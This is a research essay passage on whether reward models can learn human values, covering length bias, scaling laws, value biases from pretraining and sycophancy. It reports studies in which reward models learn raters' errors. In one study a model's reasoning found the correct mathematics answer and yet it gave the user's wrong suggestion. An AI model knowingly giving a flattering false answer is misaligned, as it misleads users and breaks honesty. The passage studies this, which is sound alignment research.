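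Language models now seem able to tell where the boundary is. A chatbot asked whether filling the galaxy with molecular smiley-faces would make people happy will explain that it wouldn't. This counts against the view that no learner could pick up such a category from data, but it doesn't show that the chatbot would use the category to choose its actions, since a model that optimized only for good ratings would give the same answer.

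In a more careful version of the argument, Yudkowsky says that a machine predicting people needs to represent what they will approve of, including what they approve of because of bribes or lies. It doesn't need to represent what they would want if they knew all the facts and had a thousand years to think, because nobody ever reaches that point and so the answer doesn't affect anyone's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports part of this, since even a complete record of behaviour doesn't determine what a person wants.

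I find this persuasive about the far end of reflection but less so about the beginning.

People reflect on their values in writing. They express regret, change their minds in arguments and explain why an earlier generation was wrong. Training a model to predict such writing favors representing how people correct their values, at least for changes no larger than those the writing describes.

Wentworth has since narrowed his claim. He thinks the things people care about, such as other people and trees, are natural abstractions, and has put the chance at 85% or more. He is agnostic about whether human values themselves are too, and thinks niceness or cooperation is a likelier candidate. If the narrower claim is true, it would be easier to describe what a preference is about, but a learner would still need to work out how to weigh one thing against another.

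"Natural category" can also mean two things. It can mean a concept that minds might form without ever having met a human, like the concept of a sphere, or one that any mind might need if it studied humans closely, like the concept of the human hand. The hopeful argument requires only the second, because language models learn almost entirely from human writing.

### Evidence from larger models

These positions imply different things about reward models, although their holders were mostly writing about AI in general.

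| Position | What to expect as size and pretraining grow |
|---|---|
| Values are a natural category (Wentworth in 2020) | Shortcuts fade, fewer labels are necessary, and different models converge |
| Training selects a model of the raters (the Goodfire post and *What Values May an AI Learn?*) | Crude shortcuts fade, but mistakes that raters reward remain or grow |
| The boundary depends on human desires (Yudkowsky) | Predictions of familiar judgements improve, but strange cases still need labels |

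All three are compatible with a declining reliance on length, and there is good evidence that this reliance does decline. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. Both larger models and more data weakened the link between an answer's length and the model's choice.

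Early in training, the models correctly predicted 82% of held-out pairs in which voters had chosen the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they had chosen the shorter one. Always picking the longer answer would have got every pair in the second group wrong, so the models never followed that rule strictly. The first figure then stayed about the same, while the second rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data. The models saw each training pair only once and the researchers tested them on other pairs, so they weren't memorising exceptions as Verhoeven and colleagues' models did.

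The models' choices remained more strongly linked to length than the votes were. Wang, Lin and colleagues interpret this as overreliance on length, but the comparison can't establish that because, like the one for jargon, it is based only on which responses the models chose, not on how confident they were.

Other tests gave mixed results:

- All sizes got better with more data at spotting well-written answers that were wrong or off-topic.
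- On questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, the smallest model didn't improve on any test, while the largest improved on all of them.
- On judgements of taste and overall quality, more data didn't help at any size, and the 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the one with 7 billion. The larger model usually came out ahead once the researchers adjusted for length and formatting.

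In a separate comparison, a model trained only on votes about mathematics scored 83.3 on RewardBench, against 84.4 for one trained on all of StackExchange. This is some evidence for Wentworth's view, since something the model learned about good answers in mathematics carried over to other subjects. But the model may have learned only to recognize competent writing, which is much less than learning human values.

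A larger reward model isn't always better. *RM-R1* (2025) points to two families of ordinary reward models in which the versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat those with 20 or 27 billion. Reward models that reason in words before giving a verdict did improve with size, from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

More labels bring slowly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a formula for how much a language model can gain from a reward model that learned from $M$ comparisons:

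$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

Here $K$ is how far the language model may move from its starting point. If $K$ isn't the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the gain by only about 41%. The formula fitted experiments with reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so returns still diminished with larger models in this range. The derivation assumes that nobody chooses the pairs for what they might reveal, so it doesn't rule out faster progress with distinguishing cases. The experiments leave out raters' mistakes because a large reward model supplied the labels.

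The evidence on convergence counts against the hopeful view. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, and words about love and friendship lower. The difference persisted when the researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data.

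The difference traces back to the pretrained language models. In comparisons of Llama and Gemma chat models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with size. This may be only because larger models put more of their probability on their most likely word, which would widen the gap by this measure. People also value both love and freedom, so the models may share the same concepts and weigh them differently. But a reward model has to weigh them, and here pretraining on human text didn't lead to a single weighting.

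Sycophancy is the most useful test of whether models learn the raters' mistakes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how a reward model can learn that agreement is good from raters who prefer it, and proves that further training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. It is unclear whether larger models are more sycophantic. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a comparison of 17 models found that larger ones resisted sycophancy better, while an earlier study found the opposite. Among models that also process images, *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports that sycophancy falls with size in small models (a correlation of −0.96), while *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025) reports that it rises with size in most of the models it covers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes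 that the trend depends on the setting, possibly because of differences in model family, preference data and test design.

One of these reasons shows up in *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), where users suggested wrong answers to mathematics problems. On hard problems, stronger models adopted the suggestion more often. GPT-3.5 never did, but it adopted suggestions on easier problems 24–32% of the time, so it probably couldn't make use of them on the hard ones. In the eight cases where a leading model adopted the suggestion, its written reasoning typically reached the correct answer and noted that the user's was wrong, but it gave the user's answer anyway. Eight cases are very few, but the model clearly had the right concept in them.

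Researchers could test this directly by training reward models of several sizes on the same preference pairs, a known share of which reward agreement with a false statement. If larger models repeated that mistake more often on new questions, they would be learning to predict the raters' judgments, including their errors. If larger models instead chose the true answer more often despite the faulty labels, pretraining would be making the intended rule easier to select, at least for truth, which is easier to check than most of what people value.
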